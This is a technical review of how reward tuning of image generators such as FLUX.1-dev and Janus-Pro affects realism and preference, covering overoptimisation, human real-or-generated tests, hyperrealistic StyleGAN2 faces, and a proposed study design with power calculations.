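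| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPS (training reward) | ImageReward | "Excellent" for realism | "Excellent" for aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 40.5% |

DanceGRPO raised the training reward but lowered the share of pictures rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 5.3%. Each version received about 2,500 ratings. The drop would be about four standard errors if all the ratings were independent, and just under two if the five annotators always agreed. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the drop is probably real.

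Developers often track a preference reward that they did not train on, but this check would not have revealed the unnatural output. ImageReward, the reward used for that check here, rose from 1.115 to 1.218 under DanceGRPO, and PickScore rose slightly too. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, by contrast, PickScore stalled or fell, but only after long training. GenEval, an automatic measure of whether the objects in the prompt appear correctly, did fall sharply under DanceGRPO, from 0.678 to 0.585.

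Raising the reward did not always reduce realism. DRaFT-LV reached almost the same HPS score as DanceGRPO, and its realism rating stayed where it was before tuning. ReFL reached a similar HPS score, but raters found its pictures less realistic and less appealing than before tuning. DanceGRPO's smaller drop in aesthetics, from 9.8% to 8.5%, could be due to chance.

SRPO changes the reward itself. HPS scores how well a picture matches a text, so adding a word to the prompt changes what the score favours. SRPO scores each picture twice and trains on the difference:

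reward = HPS(picture, prompt + "realistic") − HPS(picture, prompt + an unwanted style)

If HPS scores saturated colours higher whatever the prompt, both scores go up and the bonus largely cancels out, leaving mostly the part of the score that depends on the added words. With this reward, 38.9% of realism ratings were excellent, although the HPS and ImageReward scores hardly changed from their untuned values. A developer choosing between versions by those two scores would have rejected the version that people rated far above the rest.

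Shen and colleagues were testing their own method, SRPO, and they wrote the code for the ReFL and DRaFT-LV versions themselves. Their list of faults also closely matches those SRPO aims to remove. This could exaggerate SRPO's lead, though it matters less for the comparison between DanceGRPO and the untuned model.

The main limitation is that annotators graded generated pictures and never had to tell them from real ones, so this was not a realness test. The grades are also partly relative, because annotators were told to judge faults "compared to other images". A less glossy version in the same comparison could make the others look worse, so the 8.2% for untuned FLUX.1-dev might have been higher without SRPO's pictures next to it. Only 125 of the 500 prompts came from the photo category. The rest were for things like paintings and animation, where "realistic" can only mean free of visible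 faults.

The untuned model's pictures were also a poor substitute for real photographs. Only 8.2% of its ratings were excellent, and *RealGen* (2025) describes its pictures as excessively oily, with unnatural highlights. The study therefore measures how much a further round of tuning changed a generator that already had the "AI look", and does not show how far either version was from real photographs.

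In a smaller experiment in the same work, Shen and colleagues tested when the damage happens by tuning the generator on PickScore during the first quarter of denoising, the last quarter, or throughout. Annotators saw the three results for each of 200 prompts and marked the worst one as "hacked" if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training on the last quarter alone produced clearly more hacked pictures. This fits with how diffusion models work, since the early steps lay out the scene and the late steps settle texture and colour. But the annotators were told which faults to look for and picked the worst of three, so the result ranks the methods without showing whether an ordinary viewer would notice anything wrong.

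Runs of the same tuning method can also differ a lot in how much tuning took place. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) reports another run of DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev with HPS as the reward. The HPS score rose by 13% in that run, compared with about 3% for Shen and colleagues. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell by 7%. When the training also rewarded the CLIP score, the CLIP score rose by 5% and the gain in HPS shrank to 8%. People might have rated these versions quite differently, so a single before-and-after comparison cannot represent a method in general.

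### Janus-Pro, rated by a machine

Hong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite result. They tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a small generator, on HPS and ran it on WISE, a benchmark with separate scores for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. The realism score rose from 0.355 to 0.452. But WISE scores come from GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, so no person judged whether the pictures looked more real.

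The realism score fell when the tuning was repeated on Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version of the same generator. EvalAlign, another automatic judge, measured "faithfulness", which covers how accurately a picture matches reality. All the figures in the table come from automatic judges.

| Generator | Tuned on | Realism (GPT-4o) | Aesthetics (GPT-4o) | Faithfulness (EvalAlign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | Untuned | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.764 |
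| | HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.930 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Untuned | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.869 |
| | HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.854 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 1.068 |

After tuning on HPS, the small generator received a much higher realism score from GPT-4o but a slightly lower score from EvalAlign. Both scores fell for the large generator.

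There is some reason to be wary of GPT-4o's judgments here. In *Fine Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Correcting Anomalous Images* (2024), a small study of Stable Diffusion 3, GPT-4o rated the untuned model's pictures as more natural, but most people chose the fine-tuned model's pictures for at least eight of the ten prompts. The study was too small to show how often GPT-4o and people disagree, but it shows that they can disagree when comparing a model's pictures before and after fine-tuning.

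The pictures also suggest that reward tuning did not simply improve the generator. Hong and colleagues found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head, and such faults persisted whichever reward they trained on. Preference rewards do little to discourage these faults. In the test with 202 pairs of sound and faulty pictures, HPS was right only 53% of the time. Aesthetic Score, a model that predicts how attractive a picture is, was right in only 42% of pairs, which is 2.4 standard deviations below chance, so training on it might even encourage faults. ImageReward did better, at 68% with ties counted as half.

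The small generator's higher realism score therefore probably did not come from fixing malformed bodies and objects. GPT-4o may have rated the pictures as more realistic because they were brighter and clearer, and the aesthetics score it gave them rose even more.

Hong and colleagues then added a second reward, ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to check pictures for unrealistic faults and rewards those judged to have none. Realism then rose well above the untuned level for both generators, while aesthetics fell compared with tuning on HPS alone. The aesthetics score seems to have rewarded some of the excess colour that ArtifactReward removed. However, ArtifactReward and GPT-4o are both general models that answer questions about pictures. If they miss the same faults, a generator trained to score well with one would also score well with the other.

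### Does tuning help weak generators and harm strong ones?

The simplest explanation that reconciles the two studies is that tuning on a preference reward helps a weak generator and harms a strong one. A weak generator makes many pictures with faults that the reward can detect, and removing those faults makes the output more realistic. A strong generator has few such faults left, so tuning can raise the reward further only by exploiting the reward's quirks.

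The Janus-Pro results come closest to a direct test, because Hong and colleagues used the same reward and the same judge for a weak and a strong version of one generator. GPT-4o's realism score rose for the weak version and fell for the strong one, as the explanation predicts. The two versions' scores also converged, from 0.19 apart before tuning on HPS to 0.02 apart afterwards, possibly because the tuning moved both towards the same look. However, these are only two generators from one family, and EvalAlign shows no such pattern.

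Weak generators can also get worse if they are tuned for long enough. *PCPO* (2025) applied DanceGRPO to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, and stopped after 240 rounds because more training made the baseline's pictures worse and hardly raised the reward. Similarly, Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 of about 3,000 steps of training Janus-Pro-1B on HPS, because the scores started to collapse soon after that.

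Strong generators can improve with a better reward. Raters judged FLUX.1-dev much more realistic after SRPO. Even Janus-Pro-7B got a higher realism score from GPT-4o, 0.570 instead of 0.547, when Hong and colleagues combined HPS with a reward for including the requested objects.

Another improvement comes from Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*. They built a reward with four separate scores, one of them for realism. Their annotators worked from a scoring guide with 15 to 20 example pictures for every grade, and the reward model learned to predict the resulting grades. The researchers then tuned a generator on all four scores and had professional annotators compare it with the untuned version on 400 prompts, without telling them which was which. The result was a net preference of 41.3% for the tuned version, calculated as

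(tuned better − tuned worse) / all comparisons

with ties counted in the total. If each prompt counts once, the tuned version won on about 165 more prompts than it lost. This was a preference vote on the researchers' own method, so it shows that people liked the tuned pictures better overall without showing that they looked more real.

More votes alone do not seem to solve the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a preference reward on about five million votes covering more than 100 generators, but the training still included a separate penalty for reward hacking.

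The strength of the base model therefore matters, but so do the reward and the amount of tuning. A better version of the explanation is that tuning helps until it has removed the faults the reward can detect, and then starts to do harm. Weak generators reach that point later because they have more of these faults. Under best-of-n sampling, the half-spoiled generator likewise moves closer to real data at first and then further away. To find the turning point for an actual generator, researchers would have to test it at several tuning strengths.

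### Experiments at several strengths

No published study appears to have run a human realness test on one generator at several strengths of reward tuning. A few studies come close, but each lacks real pictures, human judges or a range of tuning strengths.

In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) tuned a fast relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a penalty for departing from the base model. They ran 10,000 steps at each of several penalty weights and report human preference. With a large penalty, the reward model's predictions matched what people preferred. As they reduced the penalty, predicted preference rose faster than actual preference. Actual preference peaked at a weight of 0.0001. At lower weights it declined and the pictures looked noisy, while the reward kept rising.

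This is the typical curve of overoptimisation, and it shows that human judgement can locate the turning point. But the curve measures what people liked, and the turning point for realness could come earlier if people enjoy slightly glossy pictures that they recognise as generated. It might also never appear, if the pictures lose variety without developing visible faults.

Other researchers varied the strength of the tuning but relied on automatic measures. *DeRaDiff* (2026) tuned the generator SDXL with four different penalties and describes the results as severely, moderately, mildly or not reward hacked. It measures the damage by FID, an automatic measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, with the unhacked version's pictures as the reference. These scores therefore don't measure how far any version was from real photographs. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tuned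 generators on ImageReward at three strengths and tracked the average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness of their pictures. Such measurements can detect a shift in colour that is too small for people to notice, but they would miss an error such as a third arm.

The visible symptoms of overoptimisation also depend on the reward. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (2024) tuned generators extremely strongly on several rewards. HPS led to repeated objects and stronger colours, while PickScore led to more muted colours. Earlier work had found that ImageReward can introduce fine-grained noise. A study with only one reward could not establish how visible overoptimisation is in general.

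The closest design is in a study of text, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026). Researchers used different rewards to train language models to imitate particular internet users. They showed 360 people a user's history with one real and one generated reply, and asked which the real user had written. This is a 2AFC realness test, but it compares kinds of reward, and the reward of most interest was itself a score for passing as human. Studying a preference reward at increasing strength would require the same test with different models.

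### A design for the missing test

The generated pictures should come from a base model and several tuned versions of it, for example three or four copies saved at intervals during one long tuning run. Researchers should choose the intervals before looking at the pictures and continue the run well past the point where it would normally stop. They could do a second run with a different reward to check that the results do not depend on the quirks of the first.

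Each version then makes pictures for the same captions, which describe a set of real photographs. Starting every version from the same random noise, as *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) did in its comparisons, removes another source of variation. The captions should be short and plain, because instructions such as "poor lighting" would hide a glossy default style and words like "stunning" would exaggerate it. They should all ask for a photograph, because tuned generators can drift towards anime when the prompt does not specify a style. Researchers could measure that drift with a separate set of captions that leave out the word "photograph".

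The test should use the first result for every caption, including failures, so that nobody picks the pictures. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a similar approach, although it tested whether pictures matched their prompts rather than whether they looked real. For each of 80 prompts, a labeller judged one random picture from the base model, one random picture from the tuned model, and the best of 16 from the base model, as chosen by an automatic picker. Including a best-of-16 version in a realness test would help separate the effects of selecting for a reward from those of changing the generator.

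Generation settings and file compression need the same care. If the tuned version ran with stronger guidance than the base model, viewers might respond to the guidance rather than to the tuning. If the photographs were compressed and the generated pictures were not, viewers could learn to tell the two apart by the compression. Running the test once with amateur photographs and once with professional ones would show how much the result depends on the choice of photographs.

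Each viewer should judge pictures from only one version of the generator, assigned at random, mixed with an equal number of real photographs. Stein and colleagues found that people judge the same photographs differently depending on the fakes shown with them. A viewer who saw pictures from both an obviously overoptimised version and its base model might therefore judge the base model more leniently. Viewers also should not see both a photograph and the picture generated from its caption, because the resemblance would give the answer away.

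For each version, researchers should report d′, the response bias, and the percentages of real and generated pictures that viewers call real. Suppose these percentages are 75% and 35% for the base model, which gives an error rate of 30% and a d′ of about 1.1. For the tuned version, they are 58% and 19%. The error rate and d′ are about the same, but viewers have become much more inclined to answer "generated". Someone who looked only at the share of generated pictures that viewers caught would see a rise from 65% to 81% and wrongly conclude that tuning had made the pictures easier to tell from real ones.

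Viewers should get no feedback in the first half of the session, to show how well they do with the knowledge they already have. In the second half, they should learn after each answer whether they were right. If a tuned version has a recurring style, its d′ should rise more between the halves than the base model's does.

### Testing several pictures at once

A test that uses single pictures can miss a loss of variety, which is common in tuned generators. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describe generators that produced the same kind of face, style, layout and lighting for different prompts. To measure this, they wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly call for variety, with 800 each for people's identities, artistic styles, arrangements of objects and photographic qualities such as tone.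 An overoptimised generator keeps producing the same kinds of picture even when the prompt specifies something else.

Some viewers should therefore judge batches of four pictures. The pictures in a batch are either all real or all from the same version of the generator, and the viewer gives one answer for the batch. The captions should cover the same kind of subject, such as portraits, so that similarities stand out. *DPOK* (2023) also showed raters pictures in sets of four, but asked which of two tuned models had done better.

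Batches are easier to judge than single pictures even if the generator never repeats itself, because there are four chances to notice a fault. Signal detection theory predicts how much easier. If a viewer adds up the impressions from B pictures, the distance between the real and generated averages grows B times. The spread grows only √B times, provided that the impressions vary independently. This gives

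d′ for a batch = √B × d′ for a single picture

An unbiased viewer would be right 70% of the time about single pictures from a version with a d′ of 1.05. In batches of four, d′ would rise to 2.1 and the viewer would be right 85% of the time. Real viewers will probably combine the evidence less well. Their results on the base model show how much batches actually help them, and if batches help more with a tuned version, that version is likely to have a recognisable pattern across pictures.

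The opposite result would be harder to interpret. If all four pictures have the same face and lighting, a viewer who looks only for faults learns little from the last three. But the similarity is itself evidence that the pictures were generated, so the two effects might cancel out. Asking viewers to explain a sample of their answers would show whether they had noticed the similarity.

A separate group of people should judge preference. They would see the base and tuned pictures for the same caption and choose the one they like more, without being told that the study is about generated images. If the same people also judged whether pictures were real, someone who had just called a picture fake might like it less for that reason.

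The combination of answers matters more than any one of them. If stronger tuning makes pictures easier to detect as generated while people like them more, the reward is predicting preference, but people are choosing pictures they could tell were unreal. If people like the pictures more and single-picture detection stays flat while batch detection rises, the generator is probably producing a narrow range of convincing pictures. If detection rises while liking falls, the tuning has gone too far by both measures.

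### How many judgements the test needs

Existing comparisons are often too small to detect moderate changes. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the only annotator was one of the researchers, who judged pictures for 30 prompts. With 30 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) used 100 pairs for each task, which lowers the margin to about 10 points.

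Suppose viewers in the proposed test have an error rate of 30% with the base model and 25% with a tuned version. If the viewers are unbiased, d′ rises from 1.05 to 1.35. The lower bound on the total variation distance between generated and real pictures rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A five-point change is plausible, since stronger guidance changed the error rate by 4.4 points for the diffusion model DiT, and truncation changed it by 8.6 points for StyleGAN's FFHQ faces.

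Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent judgements needed for each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 30% and 25%, this is 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

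Judgements from the same viewer are not independent, because some people are consistently better at the task than others. If each viewer makes m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required total increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each viewer makes 100 judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same viewer is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the total rises to about 7,400 judgements for each version. That takes 75 viewers, while HYPE used 30.

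HYPE's results suggest that even this may be too optimistic. Its 95% interval for StyleGAN's truncated FFHQ faces was about three times as wide as it would be for 3,000 independent answers, so the factor was close to 9, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. With that correlation, the proposed test would need roughly 11,000 judgements from 110 viewers for each version.

It is more efficient to recruit more people and ask each of them for less. The following table assumes a correlation of 0.05.

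| Judgements per viewer | Viewers per version | Judgements per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 122 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 87 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 75 | 7,400 |

The comparison needs at least about 62 viewers, however many pictures each one judges. But viewers who see only ten pictures have little chance to learn a generator's style, which may be what reveals an overoptimised version. Sessions of 100 pictures are therefore worth the extra judgements here.

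The test also needs many pictures. If every viewer judged the same 50 generated pictures, a few unusually convincing ones could shift the result, and adding viewers would not correct this. HYPE drew from 5,000 pictures for each generator. A pool of 1,000 captions would probably be enough here, since all versions share the same captions and unusually easy or difficult subjects affect them alike.

Detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of five takes roughly four times as many judgements. The batch test checks whether a tuned version gains more from batches than the base model does. Each gain is itself a difference with its own sampling error, so detecting a five-point effect takes about twice as many judgements in each group as a simple comparison of two versions.

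The single-picture test would still cost little. At HYPE's rate of about $2 per viewer, testing a base model and four tuned versions with 110 viewers each would cost about $1,100.

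## Studies that measure both what people like and what they take for real

In the proposed test, one group judges which pictures look real and another chooses which they prefer, because the two answers can differ. Several studies have measured both, but for finished generators rather than for one generator before and after tuning. In some, people rated generated faces more highly than photographs even when they could often tell the two apart. In another, people could not tell generated poems from human ones but liked the human ones slightly more.

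### Faces that people trusted more than photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, paired each of 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2 with a similar real face from the FFHQ dataset. In a yes/no test, 315 people judged 128 faces each and were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who first learned about common faults in generated faces and then got feedback after every answer, were right 59.0% of the time. Scientific American reported that viewers overwhelmingly recognised some of the fakes.

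A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. They were told the study was about trustworthiness, according to the summary *synthetic faces are more trustworthy than real faces*. The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Smiling makes a face look more trustworthy, but fewer of the generated faces were smiling (58.8%, compared with 65.5% of the real ones), according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces are closer to an average face, which people tend to trust.

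Trust is only a rough substitute for liking, since someone can trust a plain face and prefer a striking one. The difference in trust was also only a third of a point. But StyleGAN2 had never been tuned on a preference reward, so a generator can produce faces that are more appealing than real ones even without such tuning.

### Why generated White faces looked more human than real ones

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) split the data from the first experiment by race and found that participants were guessing for only some of the faces, although their overall accuracy of 48.2% was close to chance.

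| Faces | Generated faces called real | Real faces called real | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41% |
| All others | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50% |

White faces made up a quarter of the set, so the weighted average of the two detection rates is about 48%. People performed at about chance on the other faces and consistently did worse than chance on the White ones. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to StyleGAN2's training data, in which about 69% of the faces were White, and argue that the generator therefore learned the regularities of White faces best.

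They then repeated the test on the White faces with 124 White US residents, who called 65.9% of the generated faces real and 51.1% of the photographs. The average d′ was −0.49. Four of the five faces most often called human were generated, and four of the five most often called artificial belonged to real people. Researchers had removed generated faces with obvious faults from the sample, but they screened all races in the same way, so screening does not explain why the effect appeared only with White faces.

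Viewers who missed more generated faces tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.39 between errors and confidence. For real faces, more accurate viewers were more confident. After correcting for people who are confident about everything, Miller and colleagues found that 59% of viewers were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Researchers therefore can't fix a realness test by giving more weight to confident answers.

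To find out what had misled the viewers, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same faces. Each person rated one of 14 features, such as symmetry or how familiar the face seemed, without being told that some faces were generated. Together, the features explained 62% of the variation in how often viewers had called a face human. Faces were more likely to be called human if they were well proportioned, lively around the eyes and familiar, and less likely if they were memorable, symmetrical, attractive or smooth-skinned.

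Three of these features misled viewers. The generated faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the photographs, and viewers took all three as signs that a face was real. Proportions mattered by far the most. These cues would have worked for older generators that distorted faces, but StyleGAN2's faces had fewer irregularities than real ones.

Viewers also used some features correctly. The generated faces were more attractive and more symmetrical, and viewers took both as signs that a face was generated. But this improved their accuracy less than the misleading features reduced it. Smooth skin made viewers strongly suspicious but had no clear effect on their overall accuracy, apparently because StyleGAN2's faces were hardly smoother than the real ones. The same suspicion should help viewers more with a reward-tuned generator that makes skin look waxy.

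Miller and colleagues then trained a classifier on the ratings, and it identified 94% of the faces correctly. That implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.88 between the generated and real faces. The viewers' score of about 43% implies a lower bound of only 0.15. As with HUSE for text, the classifier had an advantage, because it used average ratings from about 20 people per feature and had seen labelled examples. Even so, people could see nearly everything needed to separate the faces, yet they misjudged more than half of them.

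### What changed with newer generators

In these studies, the newer generators have not produced hyperrealism, at least on average over many faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people real faces from FFHQ and faces generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. People called about 74% of the real faces real but only 43% of the generated ones, for a detection rate of 65.5% and an average d′ of 0.85. The test used only 20 generated faces, and about a quarter of all the faces were White, so the average could hide a small effect in that group.

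Recent quizzes gave similar results. Kim and Kim's participants correctly identified about 85% of the portraits from GPT-4o and Imagen 3 as generated. Even Pavão's hand-picked Midjourney portraits passed as real less often than the photographs, at 48% against 56%. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell the two apart when they knew the faces, which is a weaker result than generated images passing as real more often than photographs.

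One likely reason is that StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, which also supplied the real faces, while Firefly was trained on Adobe's stock pictures and openly licensed images. Viewers called 51% of the FFHQ faces real when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, 74% when they came from Firefly, and about 86% in Kim and Kim's test. The photographs and viewers were not the same across these tests, but the pattern fits Stein and colleagues' finding that photographs look less real beside better fakes.

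The link between confidence and error also changed. With Firefly faces, people were more confident when they were right. Those who said they had paid attention to smooth skin also did better. With cloned voices, people were slightly more confident when they were wrong, and they were right only 54% of the time. They still called real voices real more often than they called clones real, so the clones were not hyperrealistic. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reached the same conclusion.

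The trust advantage has lasted longer. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, a study led by Alexis McGuire, compared photographs with faces from StyleGAN2 and Firefly, the newer generator. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people identified 58.4% of the faces correctly and found the Firefly faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 ones. A new group rated trustworthiness on the same seven-point scale as before. Photographs averaged 4.03, StyleGAN2 faces 4.36 and Firefly faces 4.70. These studies did not collect trust ratings for GPT-4o or the generators of 2026, so the advantage may not extend to them.

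### Paintings and poems

A painting of a dragon cannot be "real" in the way a photograph is, so researchers studying art ask participants whether a person or a machine made it. The philosopher Margaret Boden proposed that a program passes such a test if its art is indistinguishable from human art, if people see as much aesthetic value in it, or both. These studies often find that a program meets one criterion but not the other.

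| Study | Detection rate | How people rated the generated work | Did raters see labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajewska, pictures | 75% in pairs, 46% singly | 3.3 out of 5, against 3.2 for human work | No |
| Alexander, pictures | 60% | Six of the ten favourites were generated | No |
| Ragot and colleagues, paintings | 61% | Lower for any painting presented as machine-made | Yes |
| Köbis and Mossink, hand-picked poems | Near chance | Slightly below human poems | Only some raters |
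| Porter and Machery, poems | 47% | Above human poems | Varied by group |

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, asked 46 master's students with a background in cognitive or computer science to classify pictures and to rate how much they liked two pairs, each with one generated and one human-made picture. The students preferred the generated picture in one pair, by 3.9 to 2.7, and the human-made picture in the other, by 3.4 to 3.0. Four pictures are too few to show whether people like generated art as much as human art in general.

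The students rated one set of pictures and classified another, so nobody can tell whether they liked the pictures that fooled them. They identified the generated picture in 75.2% of pairs. One pair contained Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and a version by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time. Accuracy on that pair was 93.5%, presumably because many students knew the painting. Without that pair, the average falls to about 71%.

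The students judged single pictures correctly only 46.4% of the time. Some of the gap between this score and their score on pairs comes from the format, since 75% in pairs corresponds to about 68% in an unbiased yes/no test. But the single-picture test used only three pictures, and one of them, a melancholy golden retriever in a diner, fooled 78% of the students. Replacing that picture could easily have changed the result. OpenAI had also chosen to publish the generated pictures, so they show DALL-E 2 at its best.

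Scott Alexander ran a much larger test on his blog, described in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024). About 11,000 readers judged 50 unlabelled pictures, and the median score was 60%. The two pictures readers most often chose as their favourite were both generated. This shows that people can prefer generated art without recognising it as generated. Because Alexander picked the pictures by hand, it doesn't show how often this happens with a generator's ordinary output.

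Labels can change how people rate the same picture. In an experiment that Gajewska describes, Ragot and colleagues (2020) told people that a painting came from either a human or a machine. People rated paintings higher for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they believed a human had painted them. In a separate recognition task, they correctly identified 66% of the human paintings and 56% of the generated ones. But in Hong and Curran (2019), which Gajewska also describes, participants rated the composition, expression and aesthetic value of human-made works higher whatever the label said, so the pictures themselves must have differed.

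The results for poems changed with the language model. Köbis and Mossink (2021) gave GPT-2, an early model, the opening lines of human poems to complete. Gajewska reports that people could not reliably recognise the generated poems when someone had chosen the best ones, but that they still slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew a machine was involved.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had ChatGPT imitate well-known poets and did not select the best results. Their 1,634 participants were right only 46.6% of the time and called the generated poems human more often than the real ones. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems after they were told that a human wrote them, that a machine wrote them, or nothing about their origin. They rated the generated poems higher than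 the human ones, but gave lower ratings when told that a machine wrote the poems. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the generated poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. If so, the cause resembles that of hyperrealism in faces, where viewers took smoother, more regular faces for real ones.

### Four combinations of appeal and realism

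These studies include at least a rough example of every combination of liked or not liked and taken for real or not. In the table, "liked" means rated above comparable real or human-made items.

| | Example | Which test would register a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and taken for real | StyleGAN2's White faces | Neither |
| Liked but spotted | Firefly faces | Realness test |
| Disliked but taken for real | Hand-picked GPT-2 poems | Preference vote |
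| Disliked and spotted | Generated pictures of food | Both |

*Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* is another example of the first combination. 63.2% of participants mistook AI-enhanced pictures of finished orthodontic treatment for real ones. The enhanced pictures scored 69.2 for attractiveness, and the real results scored 53.9. The 63.2% covers only the enhanced pictures, so part of it may reflect a general tendency to answer "real".

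Firefly faces are the clearest case of pictures with more appeal than realism, because the same project measured both. One group of people found them less realistic than StyleGAN2 faces, and a separate group trusted them more. The study therefore does not show whether someone who has just identified a face as generated would still trust it.

The food example is weaker. *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* found that generated pictures of food did not match real ones in realism or in people's willingness to eat the food. But it asked people to rate realism, while a realness test asks them to decide whether a picture is real or generated. Its introduction also mentions earlier work in which people were less willing to eat food they believed was AI-generated, so one answer may influence the other.

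Tuning can move a generator between these combinations. The noisy, less popular pictures that Shekhar and Zhang got with the weakest penalties probably belong in the bottom row. Moderate tuning towards a glossy style could put a generator in the second row, and selecting for attractive, flawless pictures could put it in the first.

### Why the first combination escapes notice

A generator whose pictures people like and take for real does well on both measures, even if it makes some kinds of picture far too often. This is because neither measure records how common each kind is in real data.

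Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured how far the shapes of real and generated faces were from the average real face of the same gender and race. They used McGuire's collection of 400 photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 Firefly faces, and software located 478 points on each face. Both sets of generated faces were closer to the average than the photographs were, by about half a standard deviation.

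Ivory and Nightingale divided the faces into 24 groups by source, gender and race. People were not significantly better or worse at telling whether the more average faces were real or generated in any group, but they trusted these faces more in ten groups and less in only one. The effect was strongest for White women generated by StyleGAN2, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points for each standard deviation increase in averageness.

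A developer who rewarded trustworthy-looking faces might therefore get more average ones, and viewers would be no better at spotting them as generated. These are correlations among existing faces, so tuning might change other features too. The result counts against the idea that generated faces pass as real because their shapes are average. Miller and colleagues had also found that generated faces looked less distinctive, but that viewers did not use this as a clue.

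Someone who could measure facial shape exactly would do better than these viewers. A shift of half a standard deviation would give that person a d′ of 0.5 and a detection rate of 60% on single faces. With 16 independent faces from the same source, d′ would rise to 2 and the detection rate to 84%. The pictures contain this information, but the difference may be too subtle for people to see even in a batch.

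A real-or-generated test is less likely to miss added attractiveness. *AI Hyperrealism* found that attractiveness made faces look less human when the other 13 features stayed the same. But a generator that made faces more attractive by giving them better proportions might still make them look more human overall, because proportions had a much larger effect. This matters for reward tuning because *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that attractive faces distort both reward models and public rankings of generators.

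The racial difference in hyperrealism shows how badly a test score can mislead. Suppose StyleGAN2 switched from making a balanced set of faces to making only White ones. If viewers kept judging each face as before, the detection rate would fall from 48% to 41%, and the HYPE score would improve from 52% to 59%. Yet the generator would no longer make faces from three of the four groups in the test, so the total variation distance (TV) would be at least 0.75. In practice, viewers might notice that every non-White face was a photograph, but they would be less likely to notice a gradual change in jaw shape.

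### Does it matter if nobody notices?

One could reasonably argue that a picture people like and accept has nothing wrong with it. Most people want one good picture at a time. On this view, reward tuning is meant to move a generator away from its training data, which includes blurred and badly lit pictures nobody would ask for.

By the same reasoning, a rising reward is not overoptimisation as long as people prefer the pictures. The definition of reward hacking in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* fits this view because it covers only faults that people notice.

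*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, suggests that hyperrealism could be an advantage in such exercises, because a synthetic voice might exaggerate the calm qualities that help listeners relax. This is speculative, but listeners are unlikely to object to a voice that is calmer than the average person's.

Whether the shift causes harm depends on what people use the pictures for. The enhanced orthodontic pictures were more attractive than real results, which would be harmless in a film advertisement. If a clinic showed them to patients as typical outcomes, many patients would expect more than the treatment could deliver, especially those who liked the pictures and believed they were real.

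Researchers who use generated faces in experiments have a similar problem. Miller and colleagues warn that StyleGAN2's White faces look more human than its other faces, so a study that compares reactions to different races could confuse race with apparent humanness. Its conclusions could be wrong even if no participant noticed anything. In both examples, people draw conclusions about the world from the pictures, partly from how often each kind of face or result appears.

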